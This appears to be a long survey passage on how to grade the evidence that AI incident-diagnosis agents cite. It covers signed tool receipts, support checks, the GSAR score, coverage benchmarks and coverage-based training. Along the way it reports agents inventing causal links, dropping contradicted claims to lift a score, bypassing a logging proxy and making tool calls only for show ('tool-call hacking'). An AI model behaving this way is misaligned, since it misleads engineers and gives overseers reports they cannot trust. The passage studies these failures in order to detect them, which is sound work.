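The symbol ‖ means the items are joined end to end. The event log lists everything in order, up to and including the answer. To check a receipt, a program recomputes D from the saved items and compares it with the stored value. If anyone has replaced one of the items, the two values differ. But D is computed without a secret key, so someone who could replace all the items and D could make a consistent forgery. Hu and colleagues assume that the software that runs the agent and records its actions is trustworthy.

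They started with valid receipts and made 1,280 substitutions, such as swapping receipts between runs or replacing the cited text. The full check detected 1,275 of them. They also tested a simpler design that stores the citation and the log separately and gives both the same run identifier. It detected 94.5% of swaps between runs, compared with 99.2% for the full check, so a run identifier would prevent most mix-ups like the one in the payments example. But the simpler design detected only 22.7% of cases in which a claim was moved to another claim's evidence, compared with 99.2% for the full check.

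A valid receipt doesn't mean the evidence supports the claim. On 384 human-labeled pairs of claims and source passages, a rule that accepted every claim with a valid receipt accepted 93.75% of the unsupported claims. The cart deployment in C4 could also have a valid receipt.

### A proxy that signs every call

*Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) focuses on separating the recorder from the agent. A separate program, called a proxy, passes messages between the agent and its tools and signs a receipt for each call. The proxy keeps the signing key. Unlike NabaOS, *Epistemic Guard* uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so a grader can verify a receipt without being able to create one.

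Each receipt records whether the tool ran the call and whether the call succeeded:

| What happened | Executed | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The query finished normally | Yes | Yes |
| The tool returned an error | Yes | No |
| The tool rejected the query's parameters | No | No |
| The tool crashed during the call | Yes | No |

The proxy correctly classified all 40 test calls, ten of each kind. These labels would help catch imagined tool output. If an agent quotes log lines from a query that never succeeded, the receipt shows that the query couldn't have supplied them.

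*Epistemic Guard* also checks the agent's reply. A small language model finds sentences that claim a completed action, and code looks for a successful receipt with a matching action and target. The check was 93.2% accurate on 250 prepared examples and 76.67% accurate on 60 live runs through the proxy. In the live runs, it caught 25 of the 26 replies with unsupported claims but also flagged 13 of the 34 without them.

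Six of those 13 mistakes involved tools with names the checker didn't recognize, such as `execute_sql`. The other seven were replies in which the agent truthfully reported a failed attempt. Maxwell accepts frequent false alarms because each one only causes a retry, while a missed fabrication can corrupt saved data. If the checker were used in a training reward, the same false alarms would discourage agents from reporting failed queries.

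The reply check also wouldn't catch C5. It looks for claims that the agent changed something outside the conversation, such as writing a file, and passes any reply without one. Hu and colleagues' receipts are closer to what a diagnosis report needs because they tie a claim to a particular passage. The part of *Epistemic Guard* the grader can use is its proxy, which logs which calls succeeded and what the agent requested. The *Epistemic Guard* receipt stores only a fingerprint of the output, so the grader would also have to save the output to see which records came back.

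The proxy's log is complete only if every tool call goes through the proxy. Maxwell notes that agents can bypass it through routes such as direct shell access and built-in web tools. An agent that opens a log file from the shell leaves no receipt, so the retrieval check would reject an accurate quote from that file.

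## Whether the cited record supports the claim

The cart deployment in C4 passes the existence and retrieval checks, but the record doesn't show that the deployment contributed to the payments failure. The same record would fully support the claim that a new cart version went live at 14:01, so a support check has to test the record and the claim together.

Research agents that cite web pages often fail this kind of check. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues tested 14 models on 130 research questions in *Cited but Not Verified* (2026). For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the facts cited to them. Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which allowed more searching, lowered the share of supported facts from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for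 Claude Opus 4.6.

The method may overstate the problem, because it applies a citation at the end of a passage to every uncited sentence before it and counts uncertain cases as failures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions another benchmark in which citation accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. Neither evaluation covers diagnosis reports, but Kim and colleagues' agents misread real data in most of their runs, so unsupported claims are probably common in those reports too.

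### What a program can test

A program can test a claim only if the report breaks it into parts. C4 could look like this:

```
record:  14:01:00 deployment/cart rollout complete
cause:   cart deployment, 14:01:00
effect:  payments timeouts, first logged at 14:02:41
link:    (none given)
```

The grader can then run several tests:

| Test | A claim that fails it | Result for C4 |
|---|---|---|
| Right component | The cart had 412 timeouts, citing the payments log | Passes |
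| Right time | Yesterday's alert shows a problem today | Passes |
| Cause before effect | A background save at 12:20 caused memory problems that began at 12:15 | Passes |
| Direction and size | The error rate rose by 200%, when it rose by 20% | Doesn't apply |
| Difference from a baseline | Processor use of 26% shows an overload, when 25% is normal | Doesn't apply |
| Known dependency | Disk writes on one machine slowed a service that runs on another | Fails if the cart never calls payments |

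The examples for order, size and dependency are adapted from the instructions that Riddell and colleagues gave GPT-5 for labeling transcripts. They also cover agents that blame one copy of a service when every copy has the same alerts, and agents that blame the service that reported an error instead of the one that caused it. For example, if a web service logs "an error occurred in a downstream service", the fault is probably in the downstream service.

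GPT-5 applied all of these tests. The researchers also gave it the true cause and told it not to mark a claim as faulty just because the claim disagreed with that cause. Ordinary code can compare timestamps or look up a dependency without being given the true cause, so the true cause can't influence the result.

When clocks on different machines disagree, as they did by more than five minutes in the *OpenRCA* trace, a cause can appear to come after its effect. Within one request, the grader can check the order of events using the links between spans instead of the clocks. Elastic recommends a similar link for logs, where each service includes in its error message the name of the service whose failure triggered the error.

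A grader should also compare the cause with the time the effect began, not the time it was logged. The first request to time out had already waited 30 seconds, so the effect began at about 14:02:11. A grader that used the log time would accept a cause at 14:02:30, when requests were already stuck.

A baseline test needs a period when the system was healthy, preferably with similar traffic, since normal load can be very different at noon and at night. In fault-injection experiments, researchers can identify a healthy period because they know when they broke the system.

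*EviRCA* (2026) makes a similar division inside the diagnosis agent. Ordinary code extracts the evidence, and the model does only the final reasoning.

### What needs judgment

C4 passes the test of order, but so would anything else that happened shortly before the failure. A record supports a causal claim to the extent that it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false:

likelihood ratio = P(record | claim true) / P(record | claim false)

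Suppose the shop completes 20 deployments at random times in an eight-hour day. The chance that at least one falls in the five minutes before an unrelated failure is 1 − (1 − 5/480)²⁰, or about 19%. If a deployment did cause the failure within five minutes, the record is certain to be there, so the ratio is about 1/0.19, or 5.3. If the odds that a deployment was responsible were 1 to 20 before anyone found the record, they are now about 1 to 4. Those odds justify investigating the deployment, but not reporting it as a cause.

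The dependency test can also give the wrong answer. Suppose checkout calls both the cart and payments, and the cart never calls payments. A faulty cart could still make checkout retry whole orders, which would send payments more requests. If the agent states this explanation, a program can test it by comparing the request rate before and after 14:01. But a program can't list every way one service might affect another, or decide which are plausible.

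Riddell and colleagues gave GPT-5 a checklist for identifying evidence that is genuine but too weak. It covers order in time, frequency, mechanism, whether the source of the problem is clear, whether the evidence is as specific as the claim, and whether it distinguishes this cause from others. If the claim is that someone reduced the connection limit, C1 fails the last check, because slow database queries or a surge in traffic could produce the same timeout. C1 does support the narrower claim that payments had no free connections.

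A human or a model has to make these judgments. A later section covers the errors model judges make when an agent trains against them. The grader can reduce the judgment needed by requiring the agent to fill in the `link` field, since an empty field is easy to detect and a specific explanation is easier to test.

### A failure rate without its comparison

Accurate evidence can mislead when the agent leaves out a figure needed for comparison. Elastic built a demonstration in which a checkout service calls a pricing service, which calls a currency service. The currency service began refusing about a third of its requests because its exchange rates were out of date, and checkout returned errors to customers. A new checkout release had gone live in the same minute. It failed on 27.2% of requests, while the old release, which was still running, failed on 28.2%. A report that cited only the first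 figure would make the new release look like the cause.

Each release handled about 3,700 requests. With an overall failure rate of 27.7%, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.277 × 0.723 × 2 / 3,700) ≈ 0.010, or one percentage point

The observed difference is also one point, so chance could easily have produced it. If the new release had a fault of its own, it should have failed noticeably more often than the old one.

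Elastic notes that this test works only when both releases are serving requests at the same time. The test also can't detect when a new release damages something both releases use. If the new checkout had flooded the currency service with requests, customers using the old one would have been affected equally. Flooding is unlikely here because the currency service's error message listed the age of the exchange rates as the reason.

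The cart deployment finished before the payments failure began, so there was no old cart version left to compare. The grader can instead look at the 70 seconds between the deployment and the configuration change. If the deployment had exhausted the connections immediately, the first timeouts would have appeared around 14:01:30. There were none until 14:02:41, which is strong evidence against an immediate effect, though the deployment could still have exhausted the connections slowly.

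The demonstration also included a search service that began timing out 120 milliseconds after the currency service broke and had the highest failure rate of all, 36.4%. Errors from the three checkout services appeared together in 2,043 traces, search errors appeared in 1,324, and no trace contained both. Elastic concludes that the failures were a coincidence, but the traces show only that neither failure caused the other through a request. Services can also fail together because they share an overloaded machine, and all four ran on one host. In this case, the search failures are known to have come from a scheduled rebuild of the product index.

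When Elastic gave the incident to its standard agent, the agent correctly traced the errors to the currency service. But across three runs it invented three different links between the errors and the new release, including a restart that lost the exchange rates and a new code path. It also reported a failure rate of about 38%, because it divided the 2,043 failures by the 5,331 successes instead of the 7,374 total requests.

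Elastic's engineers then wrote three queries for the agent, one to compare releases, one to group errors by trace, and one to return records it could cite. They also told it to name an observation that would disprove each possible cause, and to run the query that could find that observation. The new agent dismissed both the release and the search failures in 72 seconds. It listed the time when the exchange rates stopped updating as a gap in the data. The queries seem to account for most of the improvement, since an agent with the queries and only one line of instructions also dismissed both every time. But the engineers wrote the queries knowing which mistakes the standard agent had made on this incident, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the method works on an unfamiliar failure.

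A grader can apply the same idea without relying on the agent. When a report cites a rate for one release, server or region, the grader can run the same query for the others. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) describes a rule that looks for selective evidence by comparing every pair of items under a claim and flagging pairs that express the same relationship about different or opposite things. The rule compares only the items it is given, so the grader would have to add the missing comparison first.

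Asking a model to spot selective quotation is less reliable. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) let model judges choose a "conflicting" verdict, which explicitly covered cherry-picked evidence, or a verdict of insufficient information, but the judges used these verdicts too rarely.

### Combining the verdicts into a score

A report contains many claims, so a grader also needs a way to combine its verdicts. Kamelhar (2026), in *GSAR*, proposes a score for agents that investigate operational incidents. A judge model puts each claim into one of four classes:

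- **Grounded:** the evidence supports the claim.
- **Ungrounded:** the evidence doesn't support it.
- **Contradicted:** the evidence conflicts with it.
- **Complementary:** the claim adds another valid perspective without repeating or contradicting the others.

Each claim also gets a weight for its type of evidence. Direct tool output counts 1.00, for example, and the model's own inference counts 0.60. Kamelhar gives this example:

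| Claim | Class | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Processor use reached 97% | Grounded | 1.00 |
| The request rate dropped at the same time | Grounded | 0.95 |
| A runaway background job is the likely reason | Ungrounded | 0.60 |
| A regional network problem is also plausible | Complementary | 0.85 |
| The high processor use was brief | Contradicted | 0.60 |

The score is:

S = (G + K) / (G + U + ρX + K)

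G, U, X and K are the total weights of the grounded, ungrounded, contradicted and complementary claims. The penalty ρ is 0.5 by default. For the example:

S = (1.95 + 0.85) / (1.95 + 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.85) = 2.80 / 3.70 ≈ 0.76

The system releases a report that scores 0.80 or above. If the score is from 0.65 up to 0.80, it rewrites the summary without running new queries, and if the score is below 0.65, it investigates again. This report falls in the middle range, so the system rewrites its summary.

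Oddly, because ρ is 0.5, a contradicted claim lowers the score less than an ungrounded one with the same weight. If the judge had found no evidence about how long the high processor use lasted, instead of evidence that the claim was false, the score would have been lower, at 0.70. Since ρ can't exceed 1, no setting makes a contradicted claim lower the score more than an ungrounded one with the same weight.

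C4 could even raise the score. The cart deployment doesn't conflict with the reduced connection limit, so a judge might call it complementary. The example gives the network problem a weight of 0.85 but includes no evidence for it.

### Leaving out a contradicted claim

An agent can raise its score by omitting a contradicted claim from its report. In the example, if the agent deletes the claim that the high processor use was brief, the claim's weight also leaves the denominator. The score becomes 2.80 / 3.40, or 0.82, and the system releases the report. Kamelhar's own proof shows that removing contradicted claims raises the score whenever they carry any weight. Kamelhar argues that keeping contradicted claims in the denominator prevents this, but it only stops the grader from ignoring contradicted claims that are still in the report.

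Deleting a false claim is often right, and the payments report would be better without the claim of an out-of-memory kill. But deletion does harm when the agent also leaves out evidence that matters. The log that contradicted the deleted claim shows that processor use stayed high until 14:17, which an engineer would want to know. A score computed only from the claims in the report doesn't account for this omission. To detect it, the grader would need its own list of important records, or a saved history of the agent's claims and what contradicted them.

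### Tests on Wikipedia claims

Kamelhar tested GSAR with four judge models: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The tests used FEVER, a set of short claims that people had checked against Wikipedia, so they contained no incidents or telemetry. Setting ρ to zero raised the average score with every judge. This change removes a positive term from the denominator, which always increases a score that is already above zero, so the higher averages aren't evidence that the penalty works.

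A harder test used 200 summaries that a model had written to overreach. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, 135 scored at least 0.80, but with Opus 4.7 only 24 did, so the thresholds mean little until someone calibrates them for a particular judge. Of the claims that Wikipedia refuted, the judges classed only 22% to 31% as contradicted. RAGAS, an older method that scores how much of an answer the source supports, caught 63% with GPT-5.4 as its judge. Kamelhar says this comparison favors RAGAS because any low RAGAS score counts as a catch, whereas GSAR classes some refuted claims as ungrounded.

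GSAR's scores also didn't match an independent grader's. On 50 of the deliberately flawed summaries, their correlation with grades from Opus 4.7 was −0.24 (95% interval −0.49 to +0.02). One reason was that when a summary said the passages didn't mention something, GPT-5.4 often treated that statement as grounded, which gave flawed summaries a high score. On single claims, which are much simpler than a diagnosis report, the correlation was +0.53. No human graded either set, so it is unclear whether a high score means a diagnosis is well supported.

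### Keeping rival explanations on record

Bi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *JustDiag!*, describe an agent system that saves contradictions outside the final report. A coordinating model proposes two to four hypotheses and breaks each into claims that other models can check. Those models return one of three verdicts, "supports", "contradicts" or "insufficient", along with their confidence. Each verdict becomes a vote equal to the confidence, from 0 to 1, times a priority of 1.5, 1.0 or 0.75. The score for a hypothesis is:

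Score(h) = Σ (support − contradiction)

The sum includes all of the hypothesis's claims. Votes of "insufficient" don't change the score but stay on record. In the payments incident, one hypothesis could be that the cart deployment overloaded payments, based on the claim that payments received more requests after 14:01. If the request rate stayed flat, the saved record would still include the contradiction even if the final report never mentioned the cart.

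The system can also finish without a firm answer. It marks a case as "stalled" when it can't rule out the alternatives and further checks seem unlikely to help. The output still includes the leading hypothesis, the alternatives, the conflicts and a recommended next check.

In one such case, a surge of connections had overwhelmed a machine, which in turn caused storage problems. A version of the system without this record-keeping marked the case resolved and identified the disk as the cause. The full version favored the connection surge, which matched the engineers' account, but it stopped and marked the case stalled because it lacked one check that would distinguish the surge from the closest competing explanation.

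The winning hypothesis scored 67.27, against −5.85 and −15.00 for the others. The evidence is weaker than it looks from these scores, because repeated votes on the same telemetry aren't independent. One claim contributed 23.85, and a single vote can't exceed 1.5, so the models must have voted on that claim at least 16 times.

Bi and colleagues ran the system on 66 real incidents from a large data center, with GPT-5.4 grading the results against accounts written by engineers. These were the averages:

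| Version | Quality of the diagnosis | Quality of the process | Cases completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the saved record | 57.7 | 50.5 | 62 |
| Without it | 51.0 | 44.0 | 65 |

The improvement in diagnosis is modest relative to the variation in scores between incidents, which had a standard deviation of about 20 points. The improvement in the process score is less surprising, because that score measures how well the system handles evidence, alternatives and contradictions, which the saved record was designed to expose. In a smaller test on ten incidents, removing the links between findings and evidence cut the process score from 53.8 to 35.4 but the diagnosis score only from 53.6 to 49.1. A report can therefore remain fairly convincing without the evidence needed to check it.

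In another case, the engineers attributed the failure to a burst of incoming traffic that exhausted the machine, but the system gave disk writes as the cause, marked the case as resolved and recorded no important conflicts. Its two rival hypotheses concerned processor use and memory swapping, so it never compared the disk explanation with the engineers' explanation. It had looked at only 20 of the 53 metrics. An empty list of contradictions is weak evidence for a diagnosis if the agent hasn't considered the right alternative, so a grader should search the environment's records for contradictions itself.

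### Useful evidence for a wrong diagnosis

Evidence can be useful even when it doesn't support the agent's conclusion. Jansson, Strandberg and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems*, studied this at Westermo, a Swedish company that tests its network devices every night. GPT-5.4, working either as a single agent or as several agents with separate jobs, wrote reports on two real test failures, and six employees reviewed them. The employees repeatedly said the evidence section was one of the most valuable parts, because it helped them find relevant log lines even when they rejected the proposed cause.

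The participants also said a report could mislead them. Wrong timestamps made the quoted lines hard to find, and a plausible but wrong cause could keep influencing an investigation after they had put the report aside. One participant worried that engineers wouldn't think to look at anything the agent had called normal. The participants found the agent's confidence ratings hard to interpret and wanted direct links to the logs.

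The study was small and had no independently established causes to check the reports against. It measured people's opinions of the reports, not whether people found faults faster. Jansson and colleagues also generated 120 reports to compare the two designs, but those runs measured cost, speed and consistency, not the quality of the evidence.

Still, the employees' comments suggest scoring a record's relevance to the failure separately from its support for the claim. Suppose an agent cites the connection timeout in C1 as proof that the database is down. The claim should fail the support check, but an engineer who read the log line would still know to look at the connection pool.

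## Whether the diagnosis rests on the evidence

Every citation in a report can pass its checks even when the conclusion is a guess. Suppose a second agent investigates the payments failure. It reads a timeout error and a trace in which checkout waits for payments, and cites both accurately. Then it concludes, correctly, that someone reduced the connection limit, but it never opened the change log. Both cited records exist, the agent retrieved them, and they support the claims next to them. But neither record distinguishes a reduced limit from the other possible causes of the timeouts.

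The first agent exposed its guess by citing a configuration change it had never seen. The second report contains no false citation, so a grader can catch the guess only by starting from the true cause and working out what an agent would have needed to see to establish it.

### Evidence coverage

Evidence coverage is the share of the records needed to establish the true cause that the agent inspected:

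coverage = |V ∩ P| / |P|

V is the set of records the agent inspected, and P is the set it needed. V comes from the log of tool outputs that the retrieval check also uses, so it includes records the report never cites. If a report names the right cause but the agent didn't inspect enough evidence to establish it, the report is an unsupported correct diagnosis.

Someone has to decide what belongs in P and how much of it is enough. For the payments failure, P could contain the configuration change, a timeout error and a trace linking checkout to payments. The second agent saw two of these three records, so its coverage is 67%, but the record it missed is the only one that distinguishes a reduced limit from the other explanations.

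### A stale exchange rate

*DataTrace* measures coverage for agents that diagnose data pipelines, the chains of steps that turn raw tables into business figures. Its software reads each pipeline's code and database catalog and maps which table feeds which. It then injects a fault, such as a renamed column or duplicated records, and reruns the pipeline to find out what goes wrong. Because the fault's location is known, the software can follow the map between the fault and the symptom and list the items an agent should inspect, so no person has to label anything.

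In the paper's main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million instead of $127 million. No test fails and no error appears. A date in the exchange-rate table is off by one day, so the pipeline converts payments at the previous day's rates. The wrong amounts pass from the payments table to the revenue table and then to the dashboard. The accepted evidence path is the exchange-rate, payments and revenue tables.

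Two agents both name the exchange-rate table. The first inspects the whole path, so its coverage is 1. The second reads only the dashboard figure and a build log, then guesses. The researchers score its coverage at one third, although neither item is on the path they list. That is still below their threshold of one half, so they count the answer as a lucky guess.

The threshold is lenient because an agent can pass without opening the record of the fault. An agent that opened the payments and revenue tables but never the exchange rates would have coverage of two thirds, and its answer would count as supported. The second payments agent would pass for the same reason. A stricter rule could require agents to open the record of the fault, whatever their total coverage.

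The benchmark has 83 environments and 21 kinds of fault, but the published ranking uses only 13 environments and nine kinds. Each model attempted 64 tasks twice. These are the results for seven proprietary models:

| Model | Correct | Correct and supported | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 17.3% |
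| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

On average, the models were right 48% of the time, and 18% of their correct answers were unsupported. This unsupported share wasn't clearly lower for more accurate models. The estimates are too rough to rank the models by this share, since every model's 95% interval starts at zero and most extend to about 30%.

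The unsupported share also depends heavily on the threshold. In a larger collection of 20,026 runs, it was 33% with a threshold of 0.4, 41% with 0.5 and 70% with 0.6. Such jumps are unsurprising when a path has only a few items, because inspecting one more or one fewer can move a run across the threshold. The 18% is useful for comparing agents under the same rule, but it isn't a general rate of guessing.

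Testing whether an agent's repair works is not enough to check its diagnosis, because a repair can work without identifying the cause. The researchers tested generic patches that fill in missing values or remove duplicates without any diagnosis. In 51% of the 53 tasks where the fault visibly changed the output, one of these patches restored the correct result, but the patches located the cause in only 6%.

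### When the error message gives the answer away

All 75 unsupported answers on the main board came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as a build error or a failed test, where the models gave 326 correct answers in total. In tasks like the exchange-rate example, where a number was wrong but nothing failed, the models gave 105 correct answers, all of them supported.

When someone renames a column, the next build fails with an error message that includes the column's name. In an earlier pilot, GPT-5 identified the cause of every such fault, but its average coverage was 37%, and 92% of its runs counted as lucky guesses. It could get the answer from the error message without checking the table where the column was renamed.

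To test this explanation, the researchers hid the detailed logs from GPT-5 mini and replaced the precise symptom with a generic one. Unsupported correct answers fell from 15% of runs to zero. Accuracy also fell, from 35% to 10%, so the model had been relying on the message. Each condition had only 20 runs, so these are changes of three and five runs.

"Lucky guess" is therefore too harsh a name for some of these answers. An agent that relies on an error naming the missing column is using evidence, even if it hasn't inspected the items on the accepted path. The strength of that evidence depends on how specific the message is. The name of a missing column leaves few possible causes, while "Connection is not available" leaves many. A grader could include the initial error in V and, where the error is specific enough, accept it as one way to establish the cause.

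### The same gap in live services

Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRCA 2.0*, looked for the same problem in service telemetry. Earlier datasets usually label only the root cause. The paper's method, PAVE, also labels the path by which the failure spread, working forward from a known injected fault instead of backward from the symptoms. In the payments incident, PAVE would start with the reduced connection limit, then confirm that payments ran out of connections and that checkout slowed down as a result.

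Across 11 models, agents named at least one correct root-cause service in 76.0% of the benchmark's 500 cases, but gave a verified causal path from that service to the symptom in only 61.5%. So about 19% of the diagnoses that named a correct service did not validly explain how the failure spread. Even the 76.0% is a lenient measure of success, because agents named the exact set of root causes in only 20.7% of cases.

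The 19% is close to *DataTrace*'s 18%, but the similarity doesn't mean much because the two benchmarks test different things. An agent can give a correct causal path without inspecting the records that support it. For example, an agent that knows how online shops are usually built might work out that a payments failure would slow checkout without looking at either service.

*Cloud-OpsBench* is closer to a direct test of inspection, and its standard is stricter. Instead of a single path, each of its 754 cases has a logical formula made of facts that the agent has to establish. In the case of the currency service that couldn't find its own containers, the formula is:

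M1 ∧ [M4 ∨ (M2 ∧ M3)]

The agent must establish that the service has no containers to send requests to (M1). It must then find either both the labels the service looks for (M2) and the labels the containers have (M3), or a configuration file that contains both sets (M4).

The benchmark gives two scores, partial coverage and evidence closure. Partial coverage averages the parts of the formula joined by "and" and takes the best of the alternatives joined by "or". An agent that established M1 and M2 but never looked at the containers' labels would score [1 + max(0, ½)] / 2 = 0.75. Evidence closure is 1 if the agent satisfied the whole formula and 0 otherwise, so this agent would score 0. An agent with a closure score of 0 may therefore still have found some of the evidence.

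One published example of a correct diagnosis with zero closure had partial coverage of one third, the lowest among such examples. A product catalog's latency had risen from about 2 to 4,004 milliseconds. The agent read the alerts, container status, error logs and configuration, and correctly reported an artificial delay in the code. However, it never opened the code, where a three-second pause was plainly visible.

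GPT-5 diagnosed 68% of cases correctly on each of *Cloud-OpsBench*'s two test applications. Its evidence was incomplete in 49% of those correct diagnoses on the smaller application and 43% on the larger (33.1% and 29.4% of all cases). Both shares are far above the 18% in *DataTrace*, but *Cloud-OpsBench* requires every necessary fact, while *DataTrace* requires only half the path. GPT-5 also stopped early, after an average of 5.6 steps on the smaller application.

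The software around a model can change how much evidence the model collects. The researchers ran GLM-5.1 in a basic loop of reasoning and tool calls and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, allowing up to 50 diagnostic tool calls in each. On the larger application, Codex raised the share of cases with complete evidence from 38% to 81% and accuracy from 55% to 67%. On the smaller one, it raised completeness from 68% to 83% and accuracy from 81% to 86%, but used 2.3 times as many tokens. A team can therefore reduce premature stopping without training the model.

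### Other valid investigations

A list of required evidence may penalize an agent that found the cause another way. An engineer could use the change log, a message saying "pool resized to 5", or a metric that tracks the size of the pool to establish that the payments limit changed. If P contains only the change log, an investigation that relied on the message or the metric looks incomplete.

*DataTrace* is open to this objection because it accepts only one path per task. The researchers acknowledge this and rebuilt all 64 tasks to estimate the size of the problem. In 42, the map has only one shortest route from the symptom to the cause. In seven of the 64, an agent could follow a shortest route and still cover less than half of the accepted path. Three of these seven have several equally short routes. The other four have one, but the accepted path is longer because it combines evidence from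 several symptoms. The researchers call these seven possible errors because they didn't check whether any agent had taken such a route and lost credit for it. The count leaves out longer routes that might be equally valid.

They also point out that the same kinds of fault have the highest unsupported rates whatever the threshold, with an average rank correlation of 0.84. This is reassuring about the choice of one half, but it doesn't answer the objection, because if the accepted path for renamed columns leaves out a good alternative, renamed columns will look bad at every threshold. Ratings from database experts would be a better test. The researchers have built the forms and scoring for one but have so far tried them only with simulated raters.

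*Cloud-OpsBench* deals with the objection by allowing alternative facts in its formulas and an average of 3.1 acceptable sets of evidence for each fact. Two people with experience running Kubernetes reviewed each case, which led to changes in 9.4% of the annotations.

The researchers audited 100 correct diagnoses with incomplete evidence and found five in which the agent had established the cause through valid observations missing from the annotations. Crediting such runs would raise the overall closure rates by less than two percentage points. The same group built the benchmark and did the audit, and the runs came from only three models, but a 5% error is far too small to explain GPT-5's results.

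Even perfect annotations would not settle whether a diagnosis must rest on a direct observation of the fault. An agent could rule out every other cause and correctly conclude that the connection limit must have changed, without seeing the change. *Cloud-OpsBench* gives such an investigation only partial coverage, because it requires a direct observation of the faulty state. This requirement is sensible if an engineer will act on the report, since restoring a setting requires knowing its current value, but it is harder to justify as a test of whether the agent reasoned well.

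### Training an agent to look

*DataTrace* used coverage to train models as well as to score them. It first trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to imitate examples of complete investigations. Accuracy rose from 22.8% to 34.1%, but the share of correct answers that were unsupported rose from 9.8% to 39.3%. *DataTrace* suggests that the model learned from the short demonstrations to give decisive answers, but not to collect the evidence on new problems.

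Next they trained the model on pairs of examples with the same correct answer, teaching it to prefer the one with the full investigation over the one without. The unsupported share was 42.9%, not significantly different from the result of imitation alone. The researchers note that the full investigations were also longer and used more tools, so the model may have learned to prefer those surface features.

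Reinforcement learning worked better. For each task the model made 12 attempts, and a correct answer earned more if the agent had covered more of the path. After two rounds, on about 500 new runs, the results were:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 29.2% | 36.7% |
| Supported share of correct answers | 83.7% | 94.6% |
| Correct and supported, of all runs | 24.4% | 34.7% |
| Correct but unsupported, of all runs | 4.8% | 2.0% |

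The model's evidence improved without a loss of accuracy. Most of the change came from additional diagnoses that were both correct and supported. Reading more before giving the same answers could not have produced them.

In a control experiment on renamed columns, the researchers rewarded only correct answers, and the unsupported share still fell from 62.2% to 29.2%. It fell to 20.8% when they also rewarded coverage, so about four fifths of the improvement came without any reward for evidence. This is probably because attempts that follow the evidence succeed more often, so rewarding correct answers favors them. Rewarding only the answer therefore looks less harmful than the arithmetic of a single group of attempts suggests, at least for this fault and model.

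Reinforcement learning also needs the model to make some good attempts. Qwen2.5 14B could identify renamed columns but almost never inspected the evidence for them. Its groups of attempts contained no supported answer that training could favor over the unsupported ones, and after two rounds of training its overall unsupported share was almost unchanged, at 26.3%, down from 27.6%. Before using reinforcement learning, a team with such a model would need to get it to inspect the evidence at least some of the time.

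It is less clear how far the improvement carries over to other pipelines and models. When the trained Qwen3 model was tested on renamed columns in two pipelines it was not trained on, the unsupported share of its correct answers fell from 71.9% to 37.5% in one and from 76.5% to 60.8% in the other. A related training method, which kept choosing new tasks to match the model's weaknesses, had little effect on the stronger Qwen3.6 27B. On the benchmark's main tasks, that model's accuracy went from 58.6% to 60.6% and its unsupported share from 13.3% to 13.0%. Both differences are small enough that they could be chance.

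### Inspected but not used

Coverage records where an agent looked, not whether what it saw affected its answer. In one *DataTrace* experiment, a database had a rule that every order number must be unique, but nothing enforced it, and a duplicate order inflated the totals. GPT-4o mini opened the rule in all 30 runs, and the tool output showed that the rule was not enforced and that one row violated it. The model never identified the rule as the cause, and instead identified the tables with the inflated totals.

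*Cloud-OpsBench* found that Qwen3 14B collected all the required evidence and still gave the wrong diagnosis in 21.7% of cases on the smaller application, compared with 3.9% for GPT-5. A failure to use the evidence is harder to detect when the diagnosis is right, because coverage can't distinguish an agent that reasoned from the evidence from one that settled on a diagnosis early and then opened the right files.

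One way to tell them apart is to ask a model to judge the agent's reasoning. *DataTrace* scores the share of expected steps that the agent both performed and justified. Agents consistently performed more steps than they justified. But when a second model judged the same runs, the two models' agreement on individual runs was only fair (Cohen's kappa of 0.33), so *DataTrace* relies only on the averages.

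Removing the evidence is a more direct test. In a small pilot with DeepSeek V4 Flash, the researchers reran 55 tasks. Whenever a tool was about to reveal a new item on the accepted path, they replaced its output with a notice that access was restricted. If the diagnosis had depended on that item, the agent should often have reached a different conclusion.

Hiding part of the evidence rarely changed the diagnosis. Of the 17 diagnoses that had been correct and supported, two changed, and none of the three unsupported ones did. The agent may have been relying on the error message all along, or it may have found the same facts in the evidence that was left visible. The researchers also didn't repeat the runs without hiding anything, so the two changes could be ordinary variation between runs. The pilot is too small to settle how often agents use what they inspect, but it is a good reason not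 to treat high coverage as proof of use.

### Changing the evidence to see what happens

In *Proof-of-Use*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned a similar test into a training reward. They worked with research agents, which answer questions by searching the web and other sources, rather than diagnosis agents. They noticed that agents trained only for correct answers and correctly formatted tool calls can earn high rewards even when their reasoning doesn't depend on what the tools return, a problem they call tool-call hacking.

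This behavior took two forms. In the first, agents habitually favored one tool. After training with an additional source of information, one agent made 94.6% of its calls to web search and only 3.2% to the tool that opens and reads a page. In the second, the agent made calls and then reasoned as if it had found what it needed. A diagnosis agent could do the same by running a few log queries for show and then reporting the cause it had suspected from the start.

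The method gives every returned document an identifier. After each tool call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the identifiers of the documents it will use. Ordinary code then checks that the statement has the right format, that a "yes" has citations and a "no" has none, and that the tool returned the cited documents.

The second part tests whether the agent's judgment responds to the content. Let q be the probability that the model gives to "yes, helpful" after reading the real results. The training software then alters the results and measures the new probability, q′:

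- If the agent said yes, the software replaces the text of the cited documents with passages on unrelated topics. The reward is q − q′, so the agent earns more if its confidence falls.
- If the agent said no, the software replaces one document with text that a model has written to look relevant. The reward is q′ − q, so the agent earns more if its confidence rises.

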